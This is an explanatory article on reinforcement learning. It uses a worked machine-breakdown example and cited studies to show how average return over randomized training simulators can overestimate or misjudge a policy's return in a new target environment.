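# Why average performance over training environments can overestimate return in a new environment in reinforcement learning

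## Training environments, the target environment and the gaps between them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and receiving rewards. It often trains in different environments from the one where it will be used. A humanoid robot, for example, may practise walking in thousands of simulated worlds, with different floors and different loads on its torso, before crossing a real warehouse. Its engineers cannot score it in the warehouse while it is still learning, so they train it to maximise its average score over the simulated worlds and use that average to predict how well it will do in the warehouse.

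Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* that average performance over the training environments may overestimate performance in the target environment, and that the agent may then act there in ways that are suboptimal or even harmful. They propose a pessimistic proxy, a training objective that never exceeds the agent's true performance in the target environment. The average can be too high for several reasons, and we need some notation to distinguish them.

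### A machine that runs or breaks

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to its next state. The next state can depend on chance, so the model gives the probability of each possible next state for every pair of state and action. Together, they make up the dynamics, or transition kernel, which most authors write as P. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the set-up to three signals between agent and environment: actions, states and rewards. The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

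For example, a machine in a workshop can be either running or broken. While it runs, the operator can work it fast or slow. Working it fast gives a reward of 1 per step, and each fast step keeps the machine running with probability p and otherwise breaks it. Working it slowly gives a reward of 0.4 per step and never breaks it. A broken machine stays broken and gives a reward of 0 per step.

The standard way to compare policies is to add up each one's rewards with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters; as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones. The machine has γ = 0.95, which gives the same expected sum as leaving rewards undiscounted but having a 5% chance of stopping after every step. The expected discounted sum is the policy's return, or value, in an environment,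 and V(π) is the return of policy π from the usual starting state.

Both policies of interest are easy to value by hand. Always-slow collects 0.4 forever, which comes to 0.4/(1 − 0.95) = 8. For always-fast, call the value V. The first step pays 1. With probability p the operator is then back in the same position one step later, with V still to come, and otherwise there is nothing more to come. So V = 1 + 0.95pV, which gives

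V = 1/(1 − 0.95p).

The always-fast policy is worth 20 on a machine that never breaks (p = 1), 6.90 at p = 0.9 and 4.17 at p = 0.8. Fast beats slow when p is above roughly 0.92.

### Several sources, one target

Suppose the operator has not yet seen the machine she will run, but has two simulators to practise on, one with p = 1 and the other with p = 0.8. These are the source environments. The real machine, with p = 0.9, is the target environment, where her return counts. In general, P_k is the dynamics of source k, P_0 is the dynamics of the target, and V_k(π) and V_0(π) are the returns of policy π in source k and in the target.

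Zhang and colleagues work in a setting of this kind. Sources and target share their states, actions, rewards and discount, and differ only in dynamics. The learner has no data from the target before deployment, a condition known as "zero-shot" transfer. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap between simulation and reality to all the elements of the decision process. A real camera is noisier than a simulated one, a real motor responds late, and a reward designed around the simulator may miss cases that come up in reality. Most of the theory is about the dynamics.

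The operator's two simulators are a small-scale version of domain randomization, a technique that many robotics groups use. At the start of each episode (one practice run), the simulator draws its physical parameters from a distribution that the engineers chose. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) is an early example, in which a robotic arm pushes a puck. The researchers randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm, the damping of each joint, the friction of the puck, the height of the table and the time between actions. They trained the policy to maximize expected return over the distribution of simulators, instead of the usual return in one simulator. The policy had a memory, so it could infer the properties of the arm and puck from the first moments of an episode. It never trained on the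 physical arm, yet it pushed the real puck about as well as the simulated one.

The ranges are often modest. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), the simulated robot is a Unitree G1, a humanoid that weighs about 33 kilograms. Friction varies from 0.3 to 1.0, and the torso can be up to 1 kilogram lighter or 3 kilograms heavier than normal. Every five seconds, a push changes the robot's speed by up to half a metre per second in each horizontal direction.

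The objective in all of this is the average proxy, the mean return of a policy over the source environments. With K sources that count equally it is

A(π) = (V_1(π) + … + V_K(π))/K,

and with a continuous distribution of parameters the sum becomes an expectation. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, define domain randomization in just this way, as a search for the policy with the highest average value when the simulator picks one environment at random per episode and does not tell the agent which. They let the policy depend on the whole history of the episode, as Peng and colleagues did. For the machine a memory would change nothing: every step it survives makes p = 1 look likelier, which favours fast anyway, and after a breakdown there is nothing left to decide.

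Researchers train agents in stand-in environments because training in the target environment can be expensive and unsafe. A learning agent has to explore, and on hardware that means falls and broken parts. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that agents often need too many trials, and are too unsafe while they learn, to do their learning in the real world. Even an agent that keeps learning after deployment has to be reasonably good when first deployed. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues add that in high-stakes uses, someone may have to pay to verify or audit the policy, and do so again after every update.

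Training in simulation has become very fast. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reports training walking policies for two humanoids in that time on a single graphics card, with thousands of simulated robots running in parallel under randomized masses, friction, motor gains and delays. The paper describes the usual workflow as a loop in which a team trains a policy, puts it on the robot, finds out what the simulator got wrong, fixes the simulator and trains again. Fifteen-minute training makes this loop practical to repeat.

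Training for average performance over many simulators, instead of in just one, has two advantages. First, an agent trained in a single simulator tends to find its flaws. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors and odd corner cases. A trick that relies on one simulator's quirks is less likely to work across a thousand variants. Second, according to Kirk and colleagues, a wide range of simulated conditions makes it more likely that real conditions fall near some of them.

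Researchers use the mean score, rather than the worst score or some other summary, largely because it requires no extra work. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) points out that any reinforcement learning algorithm will do, as long as the simulator redraws its parameters each episode. The algorithm maximises expected return over the episodes it sees, which is already the average, so no one has to estimate how far the simulators are from reality or add a term to the objective. However, the weights in that average are whatever the engineers choose. In the original form of domain randomization, according to the same paper, people chose broad uniform ranges that looked reasonable. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) makes a broader criticism, that most sim-to-real methods optimise proxies such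 as simulator accuracy or variability and leave real-world performance out of the objective.

For the machine, the average works out as follows.

| Environment | Always-fast | Always-slow |
|---|---|---|
| Source with p = 1 | 20 | 8 |
| Source with p = 0.8 | 4.17 | 8 |
| Average over the two sources | 12.08 | 8 |
| Target with p = 0.9 | 6.90 | 8 |

Working the machine fast gives the best average return, so an agent that maximises the average will learn to do that. On the real machine it earns 6.90, but it would have earned 8 by working slowly.

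### Overestimate and suboptimality

Two separate things went wrong there. The average promised 12.08 and the machine delivered 6.90, and a better policy was available all along. The first is the overestimate of a policy, its proxy value minus its return in the target:

overestimate = A(π) − V_0(π).

The second is its suboptimality, the return of the best policy for the target minus the return of the chosen one there:

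suboptimality = V_0(π*) − V_0(π), where π* is the best policy for the target.

For always-fast, the overestimate is about 5.2 and the suboptimality is 1.10. The overestimate can be negative, although suboptimality never is. If the real machine had been unbreakable, for example, always-fast's return would have been 20, which is higher than the forecast of 12.08.

Small changes to the machine example show that either the overestimate or the suboptimality can be positive while the other is zero. Suppose the reward for working slowly is 0.3 instead of 0.4, so that always working slowly returns 6 in every environment. The agent still learns to work fast, and the training average is still too high by 5.2, but working fast is now the best choice on the real machine, so the suboptimality is zero. Now suppose the reward for working slowly is 0.4 again, the agent trains only on the simulator with p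 = 0.8, and the real machine never breaks. Working slowly wins in training, with a return of 8 against 4.17, and it also returns 8 on the real machine, so the overestimate is zero. Working fast would have returned 20 there, so the operator loses 12, and nothing in her records would show it.

Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, draw the same distinction for controllers that engineers design for one task and use on another. They compare a controller's performance on the two tasks and warn that a small loss between them does not guarantee good performance on the new task in absolute terms. They also prove that, for a fixed set of candidate policies, a policy's suboptimality in the target is at most the sum of its suboptimality in the source, the largest loss for any candidate in going from source to target, and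 the largest loss for any candidate in going from target to source. The last term is needed to cover the case of the unbreakable machine, even though nobody plans to move from the target back to the simulator. Neither policy loses anything from source to target, but in reverse always-fast drops from 20 to 4.17, a loss of 15.8. The inequality therefore allows a suboptimality of up to 15.8, and the actual figure is 12. Testing only the deployed policy would not reveal the reverse loss, because that loss occurs with always-fast, which was not deployed.

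In practice, the overestimate is far easier to measure than the suboptimality, because measuring it only requires running one policy in two places. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a walking policy for the Boston Dynamics humanoid Atlas R1 in simulation, using domain randomization and recordings of human movement, then gave it the same speed commands in the simulator and on the robot. They measured tracking error rather than return, so lower is better. Once it had settled into its stride, the policy missed a commanded backward speed of 0.9 metres per second by 0.10 in simulation and 0.20 on the robot. At 1.5 metres per second backward, it missed by 0.23 in simulation and 0.21 on the robot. The simulator therefore overestimated the policy's performance for the first command and very slightly underestimated it for the second. This kind of comparison cannot show whether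 another policy would have walked better on the real Atlas.

Authors use the phrase "sim-to-real gap" for both quantities. Da and colleagues define it as a policy's score in the simulator minus the same policy's score in reality, which is the overestimate. Chen and colleagues define it as the value of the best policy for the real world minus the real-world value of the learned policy, which is the suboptimality, so a bound on their gap does not bound the overestimate. In their introduction, they also use the phrase for the mismatch between the environments themselves. Fickinger and colleagues use the same formula as Chen and colleagues, but the sentence introducing it can be read as comparing the policy's value in simulation with the best possible value in reality, which is neither quantity.

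Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the "reality gap", the difference between environments, from the "performance gap", the difference in one policy's return between them. Their performance gap is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether the simulator overestimates or underestimates the policy's return. Kirk and colleagues define the "generalisation gap" as average return on the training environments minus average return on the test environments. This gap keeps its sign, and a positive gap is an overestimate in the sense used here. They caution against relying on it alone, because a gap of zero does not imply good performance. They give the example of a policy that acts at random, which is likely to do equally badly in both sets of environments.

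### Selection and shift

An agent that trains on a finite number of environments can have an inflated score for two unrelated reasons. Suppose the simulator draws n environments from some distribution, and training on those n produces a policy π̂. Let A_n(π̂) be its average return on the n environments that came up, and A(π̂) its average over the whole distribution. Adding and subtracting A(π̂) splits the overestimate in two:

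A_n(π̂) − V_0(π̂) = [A_n(π̂) − A(π̂)] + [A(π̂) − V_0(π̂)].

The first bracket is the selection term. For a policy fixed before the environments are drawn, it would be zero on average because lucky and unlucky draws cancel. But training picks π̂ because it scores well on these particular n environments, and a high score is due partly to the policy's quality and partly to luck in the draw. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) studies a closely related term called simulation optimization bias.

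The second bracket is the shift term. It would remain even if the agent had trained on every environment in the distribution, because the return in one particular environment can differ from the average over many. It comes partly from differences in dynamics, through which small errors in single-step probabilities become errors in the whole return, and partly from averaging good and bad environments together.

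In the machine example, the two sources are the entire distribution, so the selection term is zero and the full 5.2 is shift. Suppose the operator instead practises on two machines drawn at random from a stock in which half have p = 1 and half have p = 0.8. One time in four, both will be unbreakable. In that case she sees always-fast earn 20, but it averages 12.08 over the stock and earns 6.90 on the real machine. Her forecast is too high by 13.1, of which 7.9 is selection and 5.2 is shift.

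Which term matters more depends on the application. Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, is a common test of generalisation. In the standard protocol, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, researchers train an agent on 200 levels of a game and then evaluate it on the full distribution those levels came from. The target is that distribution, so the shift term is zero by construction and any overestimate comes from selection. Muratore and colleagues make a related assumption for robots by treating the real system as one more draw from the distribution of simulators. If that were true, the shift term for any given policy would average out to zero over many such robots, although it could still be large for a single robot.

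Domain randomization for a real robot has nearly the opposite problem to Procgen. The agent gets new parameters every episode and so trains on an enormous number of environments. Chance in which ones are sampled therefore matters little, but the real robot may not resemble any of them. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a real battery, whose voltage sags under load, leaving the motors with less torque than the policy was trained to expect. Simulators rarely model this effect, and randomizing friction coefficients does not make up for it, however wide the range.

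Chen and colleagues assume in their analysis that the target is among the sources, but this does not remove the shift. If the real machine had p = 0.8, like one of the two simulators, always-fast would earn 4.17 on it, and the average of 12.08 would be too high by 7.9. This error is larger than the one for a real machine with p = 0.9, which matches neither simulator.

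## Why an average over environments can mislead about a single policy

The shift term, A(π) − V_0(π), does not depend on how the operator chose the policy. If the operator had chosen always-fast by tossing a coin, the policy's average would still have been 5.2 too high. The whole error comes from using an average over several environments to predict the return in one.

Engineers still score controllers by their average return. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, averages a controller's return over a family of simulated powertrains, but each physical powertrain has only one set of parameters at a time.

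### The error can be positive or negative

The return of always-fast, 1/(1 − 0.95p), equals its average of 12.08 over the two simulators when p is about 0.966. The average overestimates the return on any machine with a lower p, which breaks more often. With p = 0.7, for example, the return is 2.99, so the average is 9.1 too high. If p is higher than 0.966, the average underestimates the return, which is 14.49 at p = 0.98, or 2.4 more than the average.

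Whether a target is harder or easier than the sources depends on the policy as well as the environment. The always-slow policy has a return of 8 on every machine, so its average equals its return on each one. Low friction makes it harder for a robot to walk, but can make it easier for a fixed arm to slide a puck across a table. A team therefore can't tell whether the average is too high or too low just by comparing the simulators' physical parameters with the real ones.

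If the target comes from the same distribution as the sources, the error is zero in expectation, but it can still be large for a single target. Suppose the operator buys one machine from a stock in which half have p = 1, where the policy's return is 20, and half have p = 0.8, where it is 4.17. The average of 12.08 is equally likely to be too low or too high, by about 7.92 in either case. A factory that buys a thousand machines can expect an average return close to 12.08 per machine.

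The standard deviation of return across the sources, here 7.92, is thus the typical size of the error for a single target, even when the engineers have chosen the right distribution. They can estimate this standard deviation from simulation alone.

### Targets that mix the same environments differently

The average can also be too high when the target is a population of machines of the same two types in different proportions. The operator's average weights her simulators equally, but in the factory that will use her policy, 80% of the machines have p = 0.8 and only 20% are unbreakable. Always-fast returns 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4.17 = 7.33 per machine there, so the average of 12.08 is too high by 4.75.

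To see what determines this error in general, let w_k be the weight of environment k in the average proxy and u_k its weight in the target population. Both sets of weights add up to 1. The ratio ρ_k = u_k/w_k is above 1 for environments that are more common in the target than in training. The target return is

V_0(π) = Σ u_k V_k(π) = Σ w_k ρ_k V_k(π).

Under the training weights, the mean of ρ is Σ w_k ρ_k = Σ u_k = 1. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so

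Cov(ρ, V) = Σ w_k ρ_k V_k(π) − 1 × A(π) = V_0(π) − A(π),

and therefore

overestimate = A(π) − V_0(π) = −Cov(ρ, V).

The average overestimates the policy's return in the target when the target gives more weight than training does to environments where the policy does badly, and underestimates it in the opposite case. Even a large change in the weights causes no error if the change is unrelated to the policy's returns.

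A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The variance of ρ under the training weights, Σ w_k (ρ_k − 1)², is called the chi-squared divergence, χ², and it measures how far the target weights are from the training weights. So

|A(π) − V_0(π)| ≤ √(χ² × Var(V)),

where Var(V) is the variance of the policy's return across the sources. For always-fast in the factory, the ingredients are these.

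| | p = 1 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight in the target | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ratio ρ | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Return of always-fast | 20 | 4.17 |

Both ratios differ from 1 by 0.6, so the square root of χ² is 0.6. The standard deviation of return is 7.92, and 0.6 × 7.92 = 4.75, which is the error.

The bound is exact with two environments, because two points always lie on a straight line, but it can be very loose with three or more. Suppose the operator trains on equal numbers of machines with p = 1, p = 0.9 and p = 0.8, so that always-fast averages 10.35. If 39% of the factory's machines have p = 1 and 61% have p = 0.8, the policy's true average there is 10.34. The bound allows an error of 5.2, but the two averages are almost equal because the changes in weight happen to offset each other.

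Engineers can measure the variance of return in simulation, but the bound's other factor, χ², depends on the target, so in zero-shot transfer they can only guess its value. They can still use the variance to compare policies. If two policies have the same average, the forecast for the one with steadier returns is less sensitive to wrong weights. Always-slow has zero variance, so its average is the same under any weights.

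The choice of weights can matter a great deal. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) trained policies for two simulated legged robots, Hopper and Walker, in one physics simulator and tested them in a second that represented the real world. They first drew masses, damping and gravity from normal distributions centred on the first simulator's standard values. They then used a search procedure that changed the means and variances, retrained the policy and checked its return in the second simulator. With the tuned distributions, return in the second simulator was on average 102% higher for Hopper and 80% higher for Walker. These figures include the effect of retraining, so they do not measure the error for a fixed policy. The procedure also needs repeated tests in the target environment.

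Without such tests, engineers often weight all their simulators equally. Zhang and colleagues object that equal weights cannot exclude a source that is unlike the target and harmful to learn from. Such a source also distorts the forecast for a fixed policy. If the operator adds a second copy of the unbreakable simulator, always-fast's average rises from 12.08 to 14.72, although the real machine has not changed.

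### The average return is not the return in the average environment

In the original example, the real machine has p = 0.9, exactly midway between the two simulators, but the average is still too high by 5.2 because return is not a linear function of the dynamics. Always-fast earns 1 at each step while the machine runs, and the chance that the machine is still running after t steps is p^t.

| Fast steps taken | Chance of still running, averaged over the two simulators | Chance of still running with p = 0.9 |
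|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

There is no difference after one step, but after fifty steps, half of the simulated machines are still running because they can't break, while the real machine has almost certainly broken.

Su and Petrik (2024) help explain this in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, where they note that being in a state reveals something about which environment one is in. By Bayes' rule, a simulated machine that has survived ten fast steps is unbreakable with probability 0.90, so its chance of surviving the next step is 0.98. The real machine's chance remains 0.9, because its survival so far was only luck.

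The size of this error depends on how sharply the return curves as the transition probabilities change and how widely those probabilities differ between sources. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a second-order approximation, due to Mannor and colleagues, for the value of a fixed policy when its transition probabilities are uncertain. With one uncertain probability, the leading term is half the second derivative of the return times the variance of that probability. For the machine this gives 3.0, but the true gap is 5.2, because the two simulators are too far apart for the approximation to be accurate. If they had p = 0.95 and p = 0.85 instead, which halves the spread, the approximation would give 0.74 and the true gap would be 0.83, about a sixth of its original size.

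A policy can therefore return less on a real machine than its average over the simulators, even when that machine is better than the simulators' midpoint. With p = 0.95, always-fast returns 10.26, which is above the 6.90 it returns at the midpoint but below its simulator average of 12.08.

Curvature can also make the average too low. Suppose a robot has to open a door, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In one simulator the door opens only to a push, and in the other only to a pull. A robot that always pushes gets a return of 1 in the first simulator and 0 in the second, an average of 0.5. If each push or pull opens the real door with probability 0.5, the real dynamics are the mean of the two simulators' dynamics. The robot keeps pushing until the door opens, and with γ = 0.95 its expected return is 0.5/(1 − 0.475) ≈ 0.95.

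Persistent differences between environments raise the average in the machine example, because one failure ends all future reward, but lower it in the door example, because one success is enough and the robot can retry. Return also varies nonlinearly with physical parameters such as friction. A walking policy that works best at medium friction and falls on very slippery or very sticky floors has a lower average return over the whole range than on an ordinary floor in the middle.

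#### Drawing the dynamics once or at every step

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish two ways to draw random dynamics. "Static" dynamics are drawn once at the start of the episode, as in domain randomization with one set of parameters per episode. "Resampled" dynamics are drawn again at every step. For any policy that depends only on the current state, the expected return under resampled dynamics equals the return under the mean dynamics. If the operator's simulator switched at random between p = 1 and p = 0.8 before each step, every fast step would succeed with probability 0.9, and always-fast would return 6.90.

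The paper's illustration has the same structure as always-fast. A process earns a reward of 1 per step and continues with probability X, which is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.95, the expected return is 3.15 if X is drawn once and kept fixed, but 1.90 if X is redrawn at every step, even though X has the same distribution in both cases.

Some algorithms replace the average return with the return under the mean dynamics, largely because the latter is much easier to optimise. Benyamine and colleagues note that finding the best policy for a static average over several models is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently. With resampled dynamics, it is enough to use ordinary dynamic programming, which works backwards from later steps and gives each state a single value. Su and Petrik describe the simplest shortcut for the static problem, the Mean Value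 Problem, which averages the transition probabilities and then solves the resulting single environment.

The replacement can also be less explicit. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studies several agents that each learn in their own environment and share what they have learned but not their raw experience. The stated goal is a policy with the highest average return over all the environments. In their algorithm QAvg, each agent keeps a table of estimated values for every state and action, and a server periodically averages the tables and sends the result back. Jin and colleagues prove that the tables converge to the best values for an "imaginary environment" with the mean dynamics.

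For the two simulated machines, this environment has p = 0.9, so QAvg would learn to work slowly. That policy would have an average return of 8 over the simulators, while always working fast would average 12.08. If the real machine has p = 0.9, working slowly happens to be the better choice. If the target is a stock of machines that are half unbreakable and half p = 0.8, working slowly yields 4.08 less per machine on average than always working fast.

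Jin and colleagues also state, as a lemma, that the average return is never below the return under the mean dynamics. The door is a counterexample, since its average return is 0.5 and its return under the mean dynamics is 0.95. Their proof assumes that, for every pair of start and end states, the average of the environments' t-step transition probabilities is at least the t-step probability under the mean dynamics. This is false unless the two are always equal, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1 for each start state, so if the average is larger for one end state, it must be smaller for another. Their separate bound on the absolute difference between the two returns does not depend on this assumption.

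*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) shows that the two returns are equal if the uncertain transition probabilities in different states are independent of each other and the agent never visits the same state twice in an episode. The machine violates the second condition because it returns to the running state after every successful step. Luis and colleagues call this condition unrestrictive because one can add the time to the description of the state, so that "running at step 1" and "running at step 2" become different states. That doesn't help here, because the transition probabilities in both states depend on the same unknown p, which violates the independence condition.

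Dependence between failures can by itself make the simulated average too high, even when no state is visited twice. For example, a vehicle has a main brake and a backup. In one simulator, the main brake always fails and the backup always works. In the other, the reverse is true. The vehicle stops every time in both. On the real vehicle, each brake fails half the time, independently of the other. These are the mean dynamics of the simulators, but both brakes fail on a quarter of attempts. With a reward of 1 for stopping, the simulated average return is 1 and the true return is 0.75, lower than in either simulator.

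In a single environment, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is not always true of an average over several environments, where the best common policy may have to act at random or change over time. With the two simulated doors, for example, always pushing averages 0.5, choosing at random at each step averages 0.95, and alternating between a push and a pull averages 0.975.

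### Averaging over the worst environments only

If engineers suspect that hard environments will be more common in the target than in training, they can average over only the hard ones. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean return over the worst fraction α of the training environments, by weight. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the return in the worst environment. If including an environment's full weight would exceed α, only the part needed to reach α is counted.

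Take always-fast and α = 0.625. The machine with p = 0.8 is the worse of the two and contributes all of its weight, 0.5. The unbreakable machine contributes the remaining 0.125. So

CVaR = (0.5 × 4.17 + 0.125 × 20)/0.625 = 7.33.

This equals what always-fast earned in the factory where 80% of machines had p = 0.8. Averaging over the worst fraction α multiplies the weights of the worst environments by 1/α and drops the others. If no environment's weight can grow by more than a factor of 1/α, no other weighting gives a lower average, because every bad environment already has as much weight as the limit allows. CVaR is therefore a lower bound on target return for every target population whose ratios ρ_k are all at most 1/α. In the factory the largest ratio was 1.6, which is 1/0.625, so the bound holds with equality and the two values match. The argument applies to each policy separately, so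 it still holds for a policy that training has selected.

Optimising CVaR can change which policy is chosen. Always-slow has a CVaR of 8 at every α, while always-fast has a CVaR below 8 when α is less than about 0.66.

The guarantee is weaker for a single robot than for a fleet. If the target is one particular source, its weight rises from w_k to 1, so α has to be as small as w_k. With two equally weighted simulators, α is 0.5 and the CVaR is 4.17, the return in the worse simulator. With a thousand, α is 0.001 and the CVaR is again the return in the worst simulator. With a larger α, if the real robot is a random draw from the source distribution, its expected return still falls below the CVaR with probability at most α.

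#### EPOpt

An early algorithm for training on this objective is EPOpt, which Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, designed for simulated robots. They write ε for the fraction α. They point out that the policy with the best average is not necessarily robust, because its performance can vary greatly from one model to another. In each round of training, the algorithm

1. draws a set of simulators at random from the source distribution (240 in their experiments);
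2. runs the current policy for one episode in each;
3. finds the return that marks the worst fraction ε of episodes;
4. discards every episode above that mark and improves the policy using only the rest.

Learning was unstable when ε was small from the start. The researchers suggest that penalising bad episodes too early may stop the policy from exploring enough to find good ones. They therefore ran the first 100 of 200 rounds with ε = 1, which is ordinary domain randomization.

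The EPOpt algorithm does not optimise exactly its stated objective. The objective ranks simulators by mean return, but the algorithm ranks single episodes, which can go badly through bad luck as well as a bad simulator. Suppose every simulator has p = 0.9. The environments are then identical, and always-fast has a CVaR of 6.90 at any ε. But one episode in ten ends with a breakdown on the first step and returns 1, so with ε = 0.1 EPOpt would train only on those episodes. Ranking by episode gives a figure no higher than the CVaR over environments, so it is still a valid lower bound, but it can be much more pessimistic when the environment is very random.

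Rajeswaran and colleagues tested EPOpt on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with randomized torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. They then measured return over a grid of parameter settings.

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with mean parameters | 1710 | 1140 | 414 |
| EPOpt, ε = 1 (plain average) | 3224 | 1060 | 1354 |
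| EPOpt, ε = 0.5 | 3122 | 1009 | 1196 |
| EPOpt, ε = 0.1 | 3063 | 579 | 2848 |
| EPOpt, ε = 0.05 | 2889 | 502 | 2633 |

Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduced the mean return by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. But the 10th percentile was slightly lower at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 1, which is the plain average, and lower at ε = 0.05 than at ε = 0.1. The drop at ε = 0.05 may be due to a shortage of data, since only 12 of the 240 episodes in each round remain. The largest gain in mean return came from replacing a single simulator with many, even when all of them counted equally.

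The theory of risk-averse training over environments is still incomplete. Benyamine and colleagues treat the dynamics as random and study policies that maximise some risk measure of the return, such as CVaR. Among measures that depend only on the distribution of returns and never prefer a lower return to a higher one, they find that dynamic programming can handle only three: the worst case, the best case and the expectation. CVaR is not among them, intuitively because dynamic programming needs a value for each state that summarises the future, whereas which environments count as the worst depends on the return over the whole episode.

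Their result does not rule out training on CVaR by other means. They suggest giving the policy extra information about the past, adjusting it directly with gradient methods, or using measures that apply risk aversion at every step. EPOpt uses gradient methods but is not guaranteed to find the best policy. According to Benyamine and colleagues, nobody yet knows whether an efficient algorithm exists for finding the best CVaR policy.

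### Targets outside the mixture

The covariance formula and the CVaR bound both assume that the target is a mixture of the source environments. A machine with p = 0.9 is a third environment with zero training weight, so the ratio u_k/w_k would require dividing by zero. With α = 0.625, CVaR for always-fast is 7.33, but the policy returns only 6.90 on this machine, so the lower bound fails even though the machine's p is midway between those of the sources.

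A smaller α would make the bound hold in this case, because 6.90 is still above the return in the worst source. But a machine with p = 0.7 returns 2.99, less than either simulator, so CVaR overestimates its return at every α. For the vehicle with two brakes, both simulators return 1, so CVaR is 1 at every α, but the real vehicle returns 0.75. The variance across the simulators is zero, so it can't be used to detect the overestimate either.

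Domain randomization can violate a hard limit even when the simulators are close to the real environment. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which a policy must keep its expected cost, for instance from collisions, within a fixed limit. Domain randomization always selects an action that exceeds the limit in the real environment, no matter how closely the simulators approximate that environment or how engineers weight them. A safe action exists, but training never selects it because it earns less reward in the simulators.

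Engineers usually respond by randomizing more widely, so that the target is less likely to fall outside the training range. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that use software tools, varying noisy text, temporary tool errors and irrelevant extra tools instead of friction and mass. But a target inside the range can still return less than the average. If the operator draws p uniformly between 0.8 and 1 instead of using only the two extremes, always-fast averages 8.26, which is closer to the true 6.90 but still 1.4 too high. According to *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), training on wide ranges also produces real-world policies that are robust but inefficient.

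To test the effect of omitting an important parameter from the training range, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a Hopper policy with a fixed torso mass while varying friction, damping and inertia, then tested it with other masses. The policy worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied in training. Robustness to one kind of variation can evidently carry over to another, but the CVaR bound doesn't guarantee it.

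They also tried a target far from most of the source distribution. They ran the policy in the target, used the observed movements to update the source distribution by Bayes' rule, and trained again. After five episodes in the target, the robot could hop forward without falling, and after eleven it had a good policy. They estimated that learning in the target from scratch would have taken more than 20,000 episodes.

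## Why picking the best-scoring policy adds optimism

When there is no shift, meaning the target environment comes from the same distribution as the n training environments, only the selection term remains. Training keeps the policy that scored best, and that score tends to overestimate the policy's expected return in a new environment.

The stock of machines, half with p = 1 and half with p = 0.8, is enough to show this. The operator draws two machines at random, scores always-fast and always-slow on them, and keeps the policy with the higher average. Always-slow scores 8 whatever she draws. Always-fast is the better policy, with an average of 12.08 over the whole stock, but on two machines it scores 20 with probability 1/4, 12.08 with probability 1/2 and 4.17 with probability 1/4. In the last case she switches to always-slow and writes down 8. Her best score is therefore, on average,

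0.25 × 20 + 0.5 × 12.08 + 0.25 × 8 = 13.04,

which is 0.96 more than any policy really averages over the stock. If she had stuck to always-fast, the bad draws would have cancelled the good ones. Choosing by score replaces the 4.17 with an 8 and leaves the 20 alone.

### The proof

As before, A_n(π) is the average return of policy π on the n environments that came up, and A(π) is its average over the whole distribution. In any draw, the highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy π:

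max A_n ≥ A_n(π).

Now take the expectation of both sides over all possible draws. Since π does not depend on the draw, the right-hand side becomes A(π). The inequality holds for every π, including the one with the highest true average, so

E[max A_n] ≥ max A.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the expectation of a convex function is at least the function of the expectation. (The maximum of a list of numbers is a convex function of the list.) Muratore and colleagues call the difference between the two sides the simulation optimization bias:

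b_n = E[max A_n] − max A.

The optimism added by picking the best-scoring policy can be zero, although it has been described as always positive. If half the machines in the stock had p = 1 and the other half had p = 0.95, always-fast would beat always-slow on every machine. The operator would then choose always-fast whichever training machines she drew, and its score on them would, on average, equal its mean return over the whole stock.

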